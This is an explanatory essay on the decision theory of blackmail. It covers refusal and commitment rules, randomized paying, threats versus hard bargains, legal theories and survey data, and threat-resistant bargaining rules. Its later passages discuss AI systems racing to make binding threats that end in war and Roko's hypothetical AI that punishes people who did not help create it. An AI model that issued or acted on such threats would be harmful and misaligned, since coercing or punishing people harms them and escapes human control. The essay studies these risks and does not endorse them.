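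The victims could also set up a fund to compensate whoever would lose the least by refusing. If one of Alice's 20 victims would lose only $3,000 from disclosure, the group could cover his loss with $150 each instead of paying her $1,000 each. This makes sense if his refusal convinces Alice to give up. If she posts his letters and the others panic, the group will have spent $3,000 and made her threats more credible.

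### Whether the blackmailer can make the same resolution

Alice can also make herself unresponsive on purpose. *The Blackmail Equation*, an account of a model by Yudkowsky, describes a stranger who knows of the Countess of Rectitude's affair with Baron Chastity. He only has to commit credibly to revealing it unless she pays. If she pays, he never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how badly doing so would have hurt him. Even the Baron could blackmail her, although disclosure would be devastating for him too.

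This suggests an objection to the refusal rule. If Bob gains by resolving to refuse no matter what Alice does, so that she has to adapt to him, then Alice likewise gains by resolving to threaten him no matter what he does. The table shows the results if Alice will post the letters only when she has bound herself to do so.

| | Bob has resolved never to pay | Bob waits to see what Alice does |
|---|---|---|
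| Alice has resolved to threaten him and post the letters if he refuses | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 |
| Alice waits to see what Bob does | 0 for both | 0 for both |

There are two stable outcomes, in which neither Alice nor Bob would gain by changing course alone. Either Bob has resolved to refuse and Alice leaves him alone, or Alice has resolved to threaten and Bob pays. The payoffs do not determine which outcome they will reach.

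*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds the same impasse between two agents who can read each other's program code. The threatener might foresee a refusal and hold back, or the victim might foresee a binding threat and give in. At first sight, both outcomes are equally plausible. The essay also reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage. If Bob can read Alice's mind but she can't read his, she can make a resolution and rely on him to see it and adapt. He can't deter her with a resolution of his own, because she can't see it.

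FDT doesn't obviously settle the matter either. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer based her decision on a prediction of the victim's, so the victim could treat his choice as determining hers. If Alice also follows FDT, she would like to treat her choice as determining Bob's. Two agents who follow FDT reach the same decision when they face the same problem, just as two calculators agree on the same sum, but Alice and Bob face different problems.

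Still, committing is riskier for Bob than for Alice, so he needs much stronger evidence that the other has not already committed. It is worthwhile for Alice to bind herself unless she thinks the chance that Bob has already resolved to refuse is above two thirds. Bob expects to lose $1,000 if he waits, because if Alice has not already bound herself, she will do so when she sees him waiting. If he resolves to refuse, he loses $10,000 if she has already bound herself and nothing otherwise. He should therefore resolve to refuse only if he thinks the chance that she has is below 10%, which is D/L again. In Mechanical Blackmail, where disclosure costs each side $1,000,000, both would need to be about 99.9% sure that the other had not committed before committing themselves.

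The outcome may depend on custom where logic doesn't settle it. Someone who threatens everybody loses money if more than two thirds of people always refuse. Someone who always refuses does worse than someone who pays if more than a tenth of his potential blackmailers threaten everybody and carry out their threats. Each custom discourages the other once it is common enough, but each could persist in a different place.

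*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a reason why some agents might not want to threaten anyone. It applies to people who choose a plan before they know whether they will be blackmailers or victims, and who expect others like them to choose the same plan. If they all threaten as blackmailers and pay as victims, each is as likely to gain $1,000 as to lose it, so nobody profits on average, and any refusal would cost the blackmailer and victim $10,500 in total. They do better with a plan never to threaten. An updateless agent might keep to this plan even after finding herself with the letters, but a blackmailer who decides from her actual position doesn't have this reason to hold back.

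Defenders of refusal have another answer, which depends on why Alice is unresponsive. If she bound herself because she expected people like Bob to pay, then what Bob would do has influenced her. On this view, he should give way to obstacles that would exist whatever he was disposed to do, but not to people who make themselves unresponsive to get him to pay. This is good advice if Alice would have foreseen that he would refuse. But if she bound herself because she wrongly guessed that he would pay, he loses $10,000, just as he would to any other blackmailer who misjudged him.

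### Commitment races

If the advantage goes to whoever commits first, both sides have a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this as a danger for "consequentialists", meaning agents who choose acts entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how the situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them.

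His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out his steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Which side commits first, in this sense, depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments before making its own, not on the dates. If Bob resolves in January never to pay, and Alice binds herself in May without having heard of it, resolving earlier doesn't help him. But an agent who studies the other side first may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before it knows enough to do so wisely.

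Kokotajlo gives an example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies heavily but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

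Such standards can differ widely. Suppose two parties are dividing $100, and the first can keep no more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $33 and the second about $67. If the first has committed to fight rather than accept less than its Nash share, and the second has committed to fight rather than accept less than its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, they will fight even though neither set out to blackmail anybody, because the two shares add up to about $117.

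In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem, and he doesn't claim that disaster is the default. One objection is that people seldom make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles, so perhaps AI systems won't either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself just by changing its code, whereas few people can make a binding lifelong vow at will. Some AI bullies may also be harder to retaliate against. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly this might have gone if she could have committed to it.

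One suggested way out of the race to commit first is for an agent to always do what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to, so that it needs no early commitment. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this might prevent commitments that are merely foolish. But if both sides avoid taking account of each other's demands because doing so would weaken their position, they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each will drive straight on if it is confident enough that the other will swerve, and both may be that confident.

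DiGiovanni also examines a proposal by Yudkowsky for two sides who disagree about what is fair. Each starts with the outcome it thinks fair, then accepts a series of outcomes that are worse for itself and also slightly worse for the other side, such as 98 and 99 instead of 100 each. Unless one side has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should meet at an outcome better than open conflict, and neither gains by pretending to want more. DiGiovanni objects that an aggressive negotiator might refuse to take part. A negotiator who expects the other side to back down anyway may worry that making conflict less damaging will only encourage that side to ask for more.

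*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that an agent can protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the method might keep slightly incompatible demands from escalating to disaster. Others have proposed a compulsory delay before commitments become binding, so that each side can withdraw after seeing what the others have done. That might suit parties who want to avoid disaster, but it is hard to see who would impose it on a blackmailer.

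DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time. Fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones because more agents will accept them. But he objects that this is only a tendency, and that agents with unusual preferences or expectations may find the risk of aggressive demands worth taking.

### Paying some of the time

Bob may not know whether Alice has committed herself. He can compromise between always paying and always refusing by paying at random, just rarely enough that no one profits from threatening him.

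In the ultimatum game, for example, suppose a proposer divides $10 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to make the fair offer. If he offers $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. Either way, she earns something on average, whereas she would earn nothing by rejecting every unfair offer.

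The same method works in Chicken. Suppose that both players get −100 if they crash and 0 if both swerve, and that if only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2. If one player instead commits to driving straight, the other can swerve with a probability of 97%, just below the roughly 97.1% at which the aggressor would do as well as with the coin toss. The aggressor then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than 2. The other player expects −3.97, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than a certain −100.

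In blackmail, the alternative to beat is making no threat, which gives Alice 0. If carrying out the threat costs her c, it stops being worth making, as in the reputation model, once the chance of refusal is above D/(D + c). She therefore loses by threatening Bob when the probability that he pays, q, satisfies

q < c/(D + c).

The more it would cost Alice to carry out the threat, the more often Bob can safely pay. The table gives the results for a demand of $1,000 and a harm of $10,000. The third column shows Bob's average loss once Alice has threatened him, if he pays almost as often as the limit allows.

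| Cost to Alice of carrying out the threat | Bob must pay less often than | Bob's average loss if threatened | Error rate below which this beats always paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 20% | $8,200 | 12% |
| $500 | 33% | $7,000 | 14% |
| $10,000 | 91% | $1,818 | 55% |
| $1,000,000 | 99.9% | $1,009 | 99% |

Flat refusal would cost Bob $10,000 in every row, and it beats always paying only if the blackmailer's error rate is below 10%. Paying at random is a modest improvement in Bob's original case, shown in the second row. The improvement is much larger in Mechanical Blackmail, where a victim could pay about 99.9% of the time and still make the threat unprofitable. If the blackmailer threatened him by mistake, he would lose about $2,000 on average instead of $1,000,000. Paying at random beats always paying even if she misjudges almost half of the people who do it, while flat refusal does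 so only if she misjudges fewer than one in a thousand refusers.

These figures assume that the blackmailer knows exactly how often Bob would pay, but she would struggle to tell a man who pays 999 times in 1,000 from one who always pays. If she thinks he pays 99.95% of the time, she expects a profit of about $500 and goes ahead. Bob could leave a margin for error by paying only 99% of the time, but this would raise his average loss when threatened to about $11,000.

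Bob also has to know c. A blackmailer normally wants her threat to look easy to carry out, so that her victim believes it. But if he already believes it and uses this formula to choose his probability of paying, she wants it to look very costly to her. If Bob thinks that posting the letters would cost Alice $1,000,000 when it would really cost her $500, he will pay almost every time and she will make nearly $1,000 per threat. Supporters of the method advise a victim who knows nothing about the blackmailer's payoffs not to pay at all, which is the same as flat refusal.

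Alice can also ask again if Bob refuses. If he makes a fresh draw each time, with one chance in three of paying, the chance that he will have paid by the third request is about 70%, and she makes an average profit of about $560. Bob therefore has to draw once and keep to the result. But in ordinary negotiations people often have honest reasons to come back with a new offer, and a rule of never reconsidering would prevent some good deals.

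*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* raises a more basic objection to policies of this type, which reject unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. These policies make threats unprofitable, but that only deters someone who chooses a policy in response to Bob's. DiGiovanni asks why Bob should be confident that Alice will do that when he takes care not to choose his own policy in response to hers. If she has already committed herself, paying one time in three costs him $7,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for always paying. The compromise still leaves him better off than refusing outright, but it doesn't stop Alice from committing first.

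Bob also has to follow the draw. Two times in three the result will be to refuse, and Schwarz's objection will then apply to him just as it does to someone who always refuses. Unless Bob has handed the decision to a device he can't override, he would save $9,000 by ignoring the result.

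## Telling a threat from a hard bargain

Bob can follow the refusal rule only if he can recognise blackmail. Sellers, employers and neighbours also tell him what they will do unless he meets their terms, and if he refused them all as he refuses Alice, he would turn down many good deals. He can't tell blackmail from ordinary bargaining by the payoffs alone, because he and Alice both do better if he pays than if she carries out her threat, just as a buyer and seller both gain from a sale.

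### The same moves from two baselines

Alice's letter is blackmail because of how she and Bob rank the outcomes. Three of those comparisons involve the baseline, which is what would have happened without the threat. Alice must prefer the baseline to carrying out the threat. Bob must prefer the baseline to paying, and he must be worse off than the baseline if Alice carries out the threat. This last condition is meant to exclude ordinary negotiation, where each side keeps threatening to walk away but walking away only puts the other side back where it started.

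Changing the baseline can change whether a demand counts as a threat or a hard bargain. Suppose Bob wants a boat that is worth $10,000 to him and $6,000 to its owner. She says she will take no less than $9,000.

| What happens | Bob, compared with no sale | Owner, compared with no sale | Bob, compared with a sale at $8,000 | Owner, compared with a sale at $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob pays $9,000 | +$1,000 | +$3,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
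| Bob refuses and she walks away | 0 | 0 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Bob refuses and she accepts $8,000 | +$2,000 | +$2,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the baseline is no sale, Bob gains by paying, and this is trade. If the baseline is a sale at $8,000, perhaps because similar boats sell for that, the same words and actions meet every condition for extortion. She is demanding $1,000 more than the baseline price and threatening him with a loss of $2,000, so D/L is 0.5.

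The choice of baseline is more serious when a child is drowning in a pond and a passer-by offers to rescue him if his father pays $1,000. The offer is a great bargain for the father compared with the passer-by having stayed at home, but compared with the free rescue that any decent person would provide, he must lose either $1,000 or his child. Most people would use the second baseline and call the demand blackmail, because they think the passer-by ought to help. But a father who then applied the refusal rule could lose his child to save $1,000.

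People in real disputes argue about the baseline for this reason. In the Cuban missile crisis, the American baseline was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet baseline was a world in which countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. When a company in a declining industry cuts pay, the union's baseline is the old wage and the management's is a profitable company. A negotiator who says he would accept less himself, but can't answer for his army or his unpredictable president, is trying to lower the other side's baseline without appearing to threaten anyone.

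Fairness doesn't distinguish threats from hard bargains either, since people can use extortion to obtain fair treatment. On some baselines, many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion. It may be more important for two sides to pick the same baseline than to pick exactly the right one, because each can then adjust to it.

### Whether it pays to be known to refuse

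A rival test is based on the target's reputation instead of a baseline. A demand is extortion if the target would be better off being known to refuse such demands, and trade if he would be better off being known to accept them. If Alice knows that Bob never pays for silence, she doesn't write and he saves $1,000, but if boat owners know that he never buys boats, he doesn't get one. Expecting payment leads blackmailers to look for secrets, which Bob doesn't want them to do, and traders to stock things he wants.

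Under this test, Alice's demand is an offer if a newspaper is willing to pay $2,000 for the letters. She will then sell them to the newspaper if she can't sell them to Bob, so he gains by being known to pay. In the pond case, fathers do better by being known to refuse if the passer-by would have saved the child anyway, but by being known to pay if she is indifferent to the child and would have walked on. A kind person who wants $1,000 therefore has a reason to seem indifferent, or even to become so, because that turns her threat into an offer.

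The test works less well on individual prices. Bob would gain if the boat's owner knew he would refuse to pay $9,000, because she might then accept $8,000. But he would also gain by being known to refuse $8,000, or anything above $6,001. Likewise, she would gain by being known to refuse anything below $9,999. The test therefore counts almost every possible sale as extortion by one side or the other. It gives sensible answers only about whole kinds of deal, such as buying boats or buying silence, and somebody has to decide what counts as a kind.

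The test may also be circular. If blackmail means a demand that people benefit from being known to refuse, then under the refusal rule, Bob should refuse whenever he benefits from being known to refuse. That is close to a tautology, and it can't be a reason for refusing. A similar problem arises if people just use "blackmail" for demands they already feel they shouldn't meet.

The test has content because it depends on how threateners behave, but it can give odd labels. Suppose Alice mistakes one refuser in five for a payer and always posts the letters when refused. A known refuser then loses $2,000 on average and a known payer loses $1,000, so her demand would count as trade. So would a threat from a criminal who writes to everyone on a list, since he ignores what any one person is known for.

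One could avoid these labels by asking what the threatener would do if she thought nobody would ever pay. Neither Alice nor the criminal would write, so both would be extortionists again. But it no longer follows that Bob should refuse them, because if the criminal carries out his threats, refusing still costs Bob $9,000 more than paying. The revised test therefore covers some obvious blackmail that the original misses, but unlike the original, it doesn't show that a policy of refusing is wise.

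Neither version resolves Schwarz's objection about a letter that has already arrived. Bob may also be unable to apply either test, because both require him to know what Alice would have done otherwise, and she has good reason to tell him she would have posted the letters anyway.

### Why the law forbids it

Legal scholars face the same problem in another form. Katz (1993), in *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting*, imagines a busybody who tells an unfaithful husband to pay $10,000 or have his wife learn of his affairs. The busybody could lawfully tell the wife, ask for $10,000, or even threaten to tell her without mentioning money, but it is a crime to combine the threat with the demand. The puzzle extends beyond secrets. Katz thinks it would also be blackmail to demand $10,000 for not calling a strike, and possibly for not giving someone's reckless 19-year-old daughter a motorcycle.

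For simpler kinds of coercion, the law uses what each person is entitled to as the baseline. As Katz explains, an offer adds to a person's options and a threat takes some away. A robber who says "your money or your life" is selling the victim something the victim already owned. A caterer does the same if he raises his price half an hour before the party, because the hostess already had a right to the food at the agreed price. The boat's owner doesn't, because Bob had no right to her boat.

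On this baseline, the busybody seems to be making an offer. The husband has no right to the busybody's silence, so the busybody is selling something that is his to sell. Robinson, Cahill and Bartels add in *Competing Theories of Blackmail* that the husband is arguably better off with the chance to pay than if the busybody had simply told the wife.

Mitchell Berman, a legal theorist, answers that telling the wife would be wrong if the busybody did it for a bad reason. Somebody who thought she deserved to know would just tell her. By offering to keep quiet for money, the busybody shows that if he does tell her, it will be because he wasn't paid. On this view, blackmail is like other extortion because the threatened act is itself wrongful.

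James Lindgren explains the wrong differently. In his account, the busybody is bargaining with someone else's leverage. The dispute over the affair is the wife's, and he is using her position to enrich himself while hiding the affair from her.

Both theorists appeal to intuitions they expect people to share, so Robinson and colleagues tested those intuitions. They gave 129 people 11 short stories in which Brian makes a demand of Victor. Participants rated whether Brian deserved criminal liability, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely). The researchers used a separate questionnaire to check that participants understood each story as intended. The table gives the average ratings for six stories.

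| What Brian demands | What he will do otherwise | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Report that Victor has killed a man | +2.5 |
| That Victor cut down an ugly tree | Post photographs of Victor having sex | +2.3 |
| $500 | Hand in the sheet Victor used to cheat in a police entrance exam | +1.6 |
| That Victor withdraw his application to the police | Hand in the same sheet | −1.1 |
| That Victor work sober, get treatment and give to an alcohol charity | Report his drinking to their employer | −1.6 |
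| The cost of repairing a car that Victor damaged | Sue him | −2.5 |

The two exam stories involve the same secret and the same threat, but only the demand for money struck people as criminal. The size of the demand mattered much less. When Brian asked for $1 to keep quiet about the killing, as a way of making Victor admit his guilt, the average rating was still +1.5.

Berman's theory correctly predicted the results of nine of the ten stories that had a clear result, and Lindgren's predicted eight. The Model Penal Code, a statute that many American states have followed, matched all ten. It excuses a person who threatens to reveal something he believes to be true if his only aim is to make the other person do something reasonably related to it, such as right a wrong. *Testing Competing Theories* (Robinson 2013) concludes that ordinary people see blackmail as a form of extortion that wrongs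 the person threatened, rather than a third party or society, and that they think it is wrong because of the blackmailer's bad faith.

These scores overstate how well the theories did. Two of the ten stories were screening questions on which every theory agreed, and the researchers excluded the 35 people who gave the unexpected answer to either. This may have removed some careless readers, but it would also have removed anyone who sincerely thought that blackmail should be legal.

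Although the survey concerns when to punish Brian rather than when Victor should refuse him, Berman's question about motive can help Victor apply the counterfactual test. If Brian wants to keep a cheat out of the police, he will probably hand in the sheet when Victor refuses, and would have done so even if he had expected a refusal. If he wants $500, he might not have threatened someone he knew would refuse.

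### Bargains that threats can't move

Another approach is to let people bargain over everything, but divide the gains by a rule under which threats earn nothing. This would avoid having to classify each demand as a threat or a hard bargain.

Some existing bargaining rules reward threats. The cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value applies when two people can pay each other. They choose the outcome with the largest total payoff and split equally the gain over a fallback in which each tries to do as well as possible relative to the other. Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that this rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If Alice acquires an option that makes no difference to her but that Bob would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500 for not using it.

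Diffractor first suggested a kinder fallback, in which each side does what suits it best if talks fail. In Bob's case, Alice would drop the matter, so he would owe her nothing. But many games have several such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them. A commenter also objected that people would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. If Alice made herself vindictive enough to enjoy posting the letters, posting them would become her natural fallback.

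Diffractor then proposed the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With two people, it works as follows. Suppose that Alice moves first, and that Bob will then do whatever is best for himself unless she pays him to do something else. She can keep the largest total still available after her move, minus what he could get on his own. Call the most she can keep in this way S<sub>A</sub>, and the most Bob could keep by moving first S<sub>B</sub>. If M is the largest total available at the start, Alice gets S<sub>A</sub> when she moves first and M − S<sub>B</sub> when he does. Her ROSE value is the average of the two:

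½(S<sub>A</sub> + M − S<sub>B</sub>).

Posting the letters doesn't help her here. It lowers what Bob could get on his own by $10,000, but it lowers the total by $10,500, which is that $10,000 plus her own $500. She does best by leaving the letters in the drawer, so M, S<sub>A</sub> and S<sub>B</sub> are all zero, and Bob pays nothing. The table compares the two rules.

| Alice's position | Bob pays under the CoCo value | Bob pays under the ROSE value |
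|---|---|---|
| Posting the letters costs her $500 and Bob $10,000 | $4,750 | 0 |
| Posting them costs her $500 and Bob $20,000 | $9,750 | 0 |
| A newspaper will give her $2,000 for them, and Bob would lose $10,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| As in the first row, but she can install a device that posts them unless Bob pays $9,900 | $4,750 | $4,950 |

The first three rows give the results one would want from a test for blackmail. Under the ROSE value, Alice gets nothing for a threat she would rather not carry out, however much it would hurt Bob. If she has a real buyer, she gets exactly what she gives up by turning the buyer away.

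Diffractor's proof doesn't cover the last row. It shows that the ROSE value doesn't change if everyone receives buttons that destroy other people's payoffs at no cost, but those buttons work whatever the other person does. A conditional threat destroys payoffs only if the other person responds in a way the threatener dislikes. Alice's device leaves the total unchanged if Bob pays, so she can keep $9,900 by moving first. She gets nothing when Bob moves first, so her average is $4,950. Diffractor concedes that such threats still benefit the threatener, though in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them and not to the harm. According to a later comment, there is a version that provably avoids the problem but still needs a lot of work.

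This is a large gap here, because "pay or I publish" is a conditional threat, and the program in Mechanical Blackmail binds the blackmailer to one. The ROSE value protects Bob from an Alice who can't bind herself, but backward induction already does that. No rule for dividing gains can protect him from someone who doesn't accept it.

### Whether punishing a blackmailer is itself a threat

Under the punishment rule, Bob tells would-be blackmailers that he will press his button if they write to him, although he would rather not press it. This fits the definition of blackmail used here, since he is threatening harm unless Alice meets his demand that she leave him alone. If she also follows the refusal rule, it seems she should ignore his threat and write anyway.

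The case for treating Bob's policy as a threat is that the tests don't distinguish Bob from Alice. Suppose the baseline is that Alice writes and Bob pays. Giving in to Bob then costs Alice $1,000, and defying him costs her the $2,000 that the button destroys, so her D/L is 0.5 and every condition for extortion holds. The counterfactual test gives the same result. If Bob knew that Alice would write no matter what he threatened, he would have no reason to waste $1,000 on the button, so she gains by being known to ignore him. Two people who both refuse to yield to threats can then be like two drivers in Chicken who crash because each regards the other's refusal to swerve as a threat.

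Bob's best answer is that this baseline already includes Alice's threat. A neutral baseline is what would happen if neither expected to influence the other. Alice wouldn't write to Bob, because posting the letters gains her nothing, and Bob wouldn't plan to punish anyone. Giving in to Bob leaves Alice no worse off than this baseline, so one condition for extortion isn't met. Bob ends up below it whether he pays her or refuses and she posts the letters. Alice can also avoid Bob's punishment by doing nothing, but he can't avoid her letter that way.

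Ordinary judgement seems to favour Bob. The people in the survey mostly accepted threats meant to stop misconduct, and the Model Penal Code's exception would cover Bob if he threatened to report Alice to the police unless she dropped her demand. The exception wouldn't cover a threat to destroy her money if destroying it was a crime.

Bob's answer is convincing when the neutral baseline is as clear as it is here, but in a pay dispute it is less clear. If the company and the union ignored each other, there would be no wage at all, so neither the old wage nor the new one is the neutral baseline. The union can call a strike punishment for an unfair cut, and the company can call a lockout punishment for an unfair strike. Kokotajlo's two AI systems are in the same position, and they go to war because each punishes bullying by its own definition. Someone who adopts the punishment rule in a dispute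 like this may be making the kind of threat that the other side has resolved to refuse.

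## How much it matters that some agents can be blackmailed

Even if Bob settles on a good rule for dealing with Alice, other people will go on paying blackmailers. Bensinger's comment about the two common rules was about how much that matters. He was discussing Roko's argument that a powerful future AI would have reason to punish anyone who had foreseen it but hadn't worked to create it. The punishment would come too late to change what those people had done, but expecting it might have changed their behaviour. Roko saw this as a reason not to build such an AI. Most people who replied on Less Wrong thought his argument failed.

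### Bensinger's argument

Bensinger granted that some agents might be open to this sort of blackmail, but he thought that not much followed. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Some decision theories probably allow agents to blackmail each other in this way, so blackmailable agents are possible.
2. Real people don't follow any decision theory consistently, and they often refuse to pay blackmailers or punish them.
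3. If the correct theory of choice says that they are right to do so, then people who reason well have no need to give in.
4. The bare possibility of blackmailable agents therefore matters less in practice.

The conclusion is modest, since "less" could still be a lot. Bensinger thought Roko needed to show either that rationality requires people to give in or that some known human irrationality makes them unable to resist, but Roko had shown neither.

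Blackmailable agents are clearly possible, since a follower of CDT pays in Mechanical Blackmail, but it is less clear whether the correct theory recommends paying. *Roko's basilisk* notes that nobody has formally shown that theories like UDT recommend giving in to blackmail, and suggests that if they did, they would not be the best theories. But if recommending giving in counts against a theory, the correct theory will favour refusal almost by definition. Schwarz, by contrast, counts FDT's refusal to pay a dollar against it.

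Even if the correct theory favours refusal, people may still pay. A blackmailer's income depends on how many victims pay, whatever their reasons. The theory might still have some effect, because someone who refuses out of habit would have no reason to stop after studying it, and someone designing an AI system could design it to refuse. But Bensinger himself says that some people give in and others resist, so it matters how many paying victims a blackmailer needs.

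### How few payers it takes

Suppose a blackmailer spends $100 on each threat, demands $1,000, and drops the matter if the victim refuses. He makes a profit if more than 10% of his victims pay, so a refusal rate of 89% wouldn't stop him. If he sends his threats by email at a cost of one cent each, he makes a profit if more than one victim in 100,000 pays.

He needs many more if he carries out his threats. Let w be the cost of making a threat and c the cost of carrying it out. If a share q of his victims pay, he profits when

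q > (w + c)/(D + c).

| Cost of making each threat | Share who must pay if he drops the matter after a refusal | Share who must pay if carrying out a threat costs him $500 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 40% |
| $1 | 0.1% | 33.4% |
| 1 cent | 0.001% | 33.3% |

A small minority of payers can therefore support a blackmailer who only bluffs. Bensinger pointed out that blackmailers would like to bluff, since carrying out a threat leaves them worse off. But a bluffer does little harm to people who refuse, apart from frightening them.

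Blackmailers who carry out their threats do much more harm than those who don't, and they do the most when some people pay and others refuse. The next table assumes that a blackmailer spends $100 on writing to each of 1,000 people, demands $1,000 from each, and spends $500 to do $10,000 of harm to each person who refuses.

| Share who refuse | Blackmailer's profit | Total loss to payers | Total loss to refusers |
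|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| 30% | $450,000 | $700,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 55% | $75,000 | $450,000 | $5,500,000 |
| 65% | He would lose $75,000, so he makes no threats | 0 | 0 |

Until 60% of people refuse, each extra refuser adds $9,000 to the total loss. Beyond that point, the threats stop and nobody loses anything. *Factors of extortion scenarios* correctly observes that nobody would gain by making threats if everyone always refused and readily punished those who tried, but a population in which only half the people do so may be worse off than one in which everybody pays. The inconsistency that Bensinger admits is therefore a serious problem for his conclusion.

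The table also assumes that the blackmailer eventually notices he is losing money. Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay, but attacks have continued to increase.

### When blackmailers can pick out the payers

A blackmailer who can recognise payers doesn't need many of them. Suppose only 50 people in 1,000 would pay. Writing to all 1,000 would cost $100,000 and bring in $50,000, so a blackmailer who can't tell who would pay leaves everyone alone. If he can identify the 50, he spends $5,000 on letters and makes a profit of $45,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that extortionists will look for whoever seems most vulnerable.

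Even a rough test for who will pay is enough to make blackmail profitable if the blackmailer drops the matter after a refusal. If the test picks out 80% of the payers and wrongly picks out 10% of the refusers, he writes to 40 payers and 95 refusers. The letters cost $13,500 and bring in $40,000. But if he also spent $500 carrying out his threat against each of the 95 refusers, he would lose $21,000 overall.

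When blackmailers can accurately tell who will pay, refusers benefit because the letters go to other people. In that case, Bensinger is right that a refuser has little to fear from the existence of payers. Payers, however, lose the protection of being hard to find among so many refusers.

Refusers are less safe when the blackmailer has to ruin some of them to get others to pay. Suppose he writes to 1,000 people, of whom 800 will refuse and 200 will pay, but only if they hear that he has ruined some refusers. If ruining 20 is enough, he makes $90,000, and those 20 lose $200,000 in total, the same as the 200 payers. Each refuser has a one in 40 chance of being ruined and loses $250 on average, so refusing is still better than paying $1,000. If he has to ruin 100, he still makes $50,000, but a refuser's average loss rises to $1,250, more than the payment. Most of the harm then falls on people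 who follow the refusal rule, and it happens because others would pay.

The possibility of blackmail also does harm before anyone makes a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential victims would prepare early. They might form alliances against threateners, acquire ways to retaliate, or hold their wealth in forms that are useless to an extortionist, such as knowledge. These precautions can take a lot of resources even if they work perfectly. Neighbours may also see weapons stocked for retaliation as preparation for making threats.

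### Blackmail without communication

A blackmailer normally tells the victim what he wants. Roko's AI can't do this, because its victims have to decide before it exists. *Roko's basilisk* explains how such a threat could work in principle. Suppose an earlier agent knows a later agent's program exactly. The later agent will do things the earlier one likes if she leaves it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. She can work this out in advance, so the threat may influence her even though nobody has sent it.

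This works only if the victim models the blackmailer accurately. Alice tells Bob in her letter how much to pay, by when, and what will happen otherwise. A person threatened by a future AI has to infer all of this from her idea of what the AI will be like. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for such blackmail even if they tried. He had reacted angrily to Roko's post in 2010, deleted it and banned the topic for several years. He later explained that he thought Roko's version was wrong but feared that some unknown variant might work.

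The blackmailer also needs a reason to follow through. By the time the AI exists, punishing people for what they did earlier would use resources without changing the past. An AI that followed CDT would therefore not punish them, and a victim who could read its program would know this. An AI that followed timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's, might have a reason to punish if it regarded its own decision and the victim's as linked, as FDT links a decision to an accurate prediction of it. But the link depends on the victim having a detailed and accurate model of the AI. If she has only a vague fear of it, her decision will be the same whether or not it would punish her, so it has no reason to do so.

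Bensinger illustrates the difficulty with a blackmailer who makes five demands, of which the victim wants to meet as few as possible. The blackmailer wants her to meet all five out of fear, without using resources to punish her for any she ignores. Each would like to cheat the other, and they have no easy way to make sure that neither does. Alice has the same temptation, but she can give Bob evidence of what she will do by posting a mild letter on Wednesday or starting a program he can inspect, while a future AI can't demonstrate anything to someone living now.

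Even a threat of torture from a possible AI gives someone no clear reason to pay unless she has grounds for thinking that AI much more likely than the others. If L is torture and D is a donation, D/L is close to zero, so act-by-act reasoning about that threat alone favours paying at almost any probability. But someone who takes such small chances seriously also has to consider other possible AIs, including ones that would punish her for helping the first.

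The victims in Roko's scenario also have an unusual counterthreat. They can try to prevent the blackmailing AI from existing, as Roko recommended. The AI's threats would backfire if they made people less willing to build it.

Bensinger's conclusion is therefore well supported for blackmail without communication, though mostly because the conditions for such blackmail are hard to meet. It is less well supported for ordinary blackmail, where a letter is usually enough to meet those conditions.

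### Why some researchers expect threats to matter

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, is more worried about threats than Bensinger was. It studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems that can make binding commitments. *Roko's basilisk* notes that an agent that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat, even when doing so would leave it worse off.

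DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time for each to verify what the other has done, both may make the demand before discovering that the two are incompatible. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if they clash, but that would give the other a reason to ask for more, so each may prefer to make its demand unconditional. This is much the same impasse as when Alice resolves to threaten and Bob resolves to refuse.

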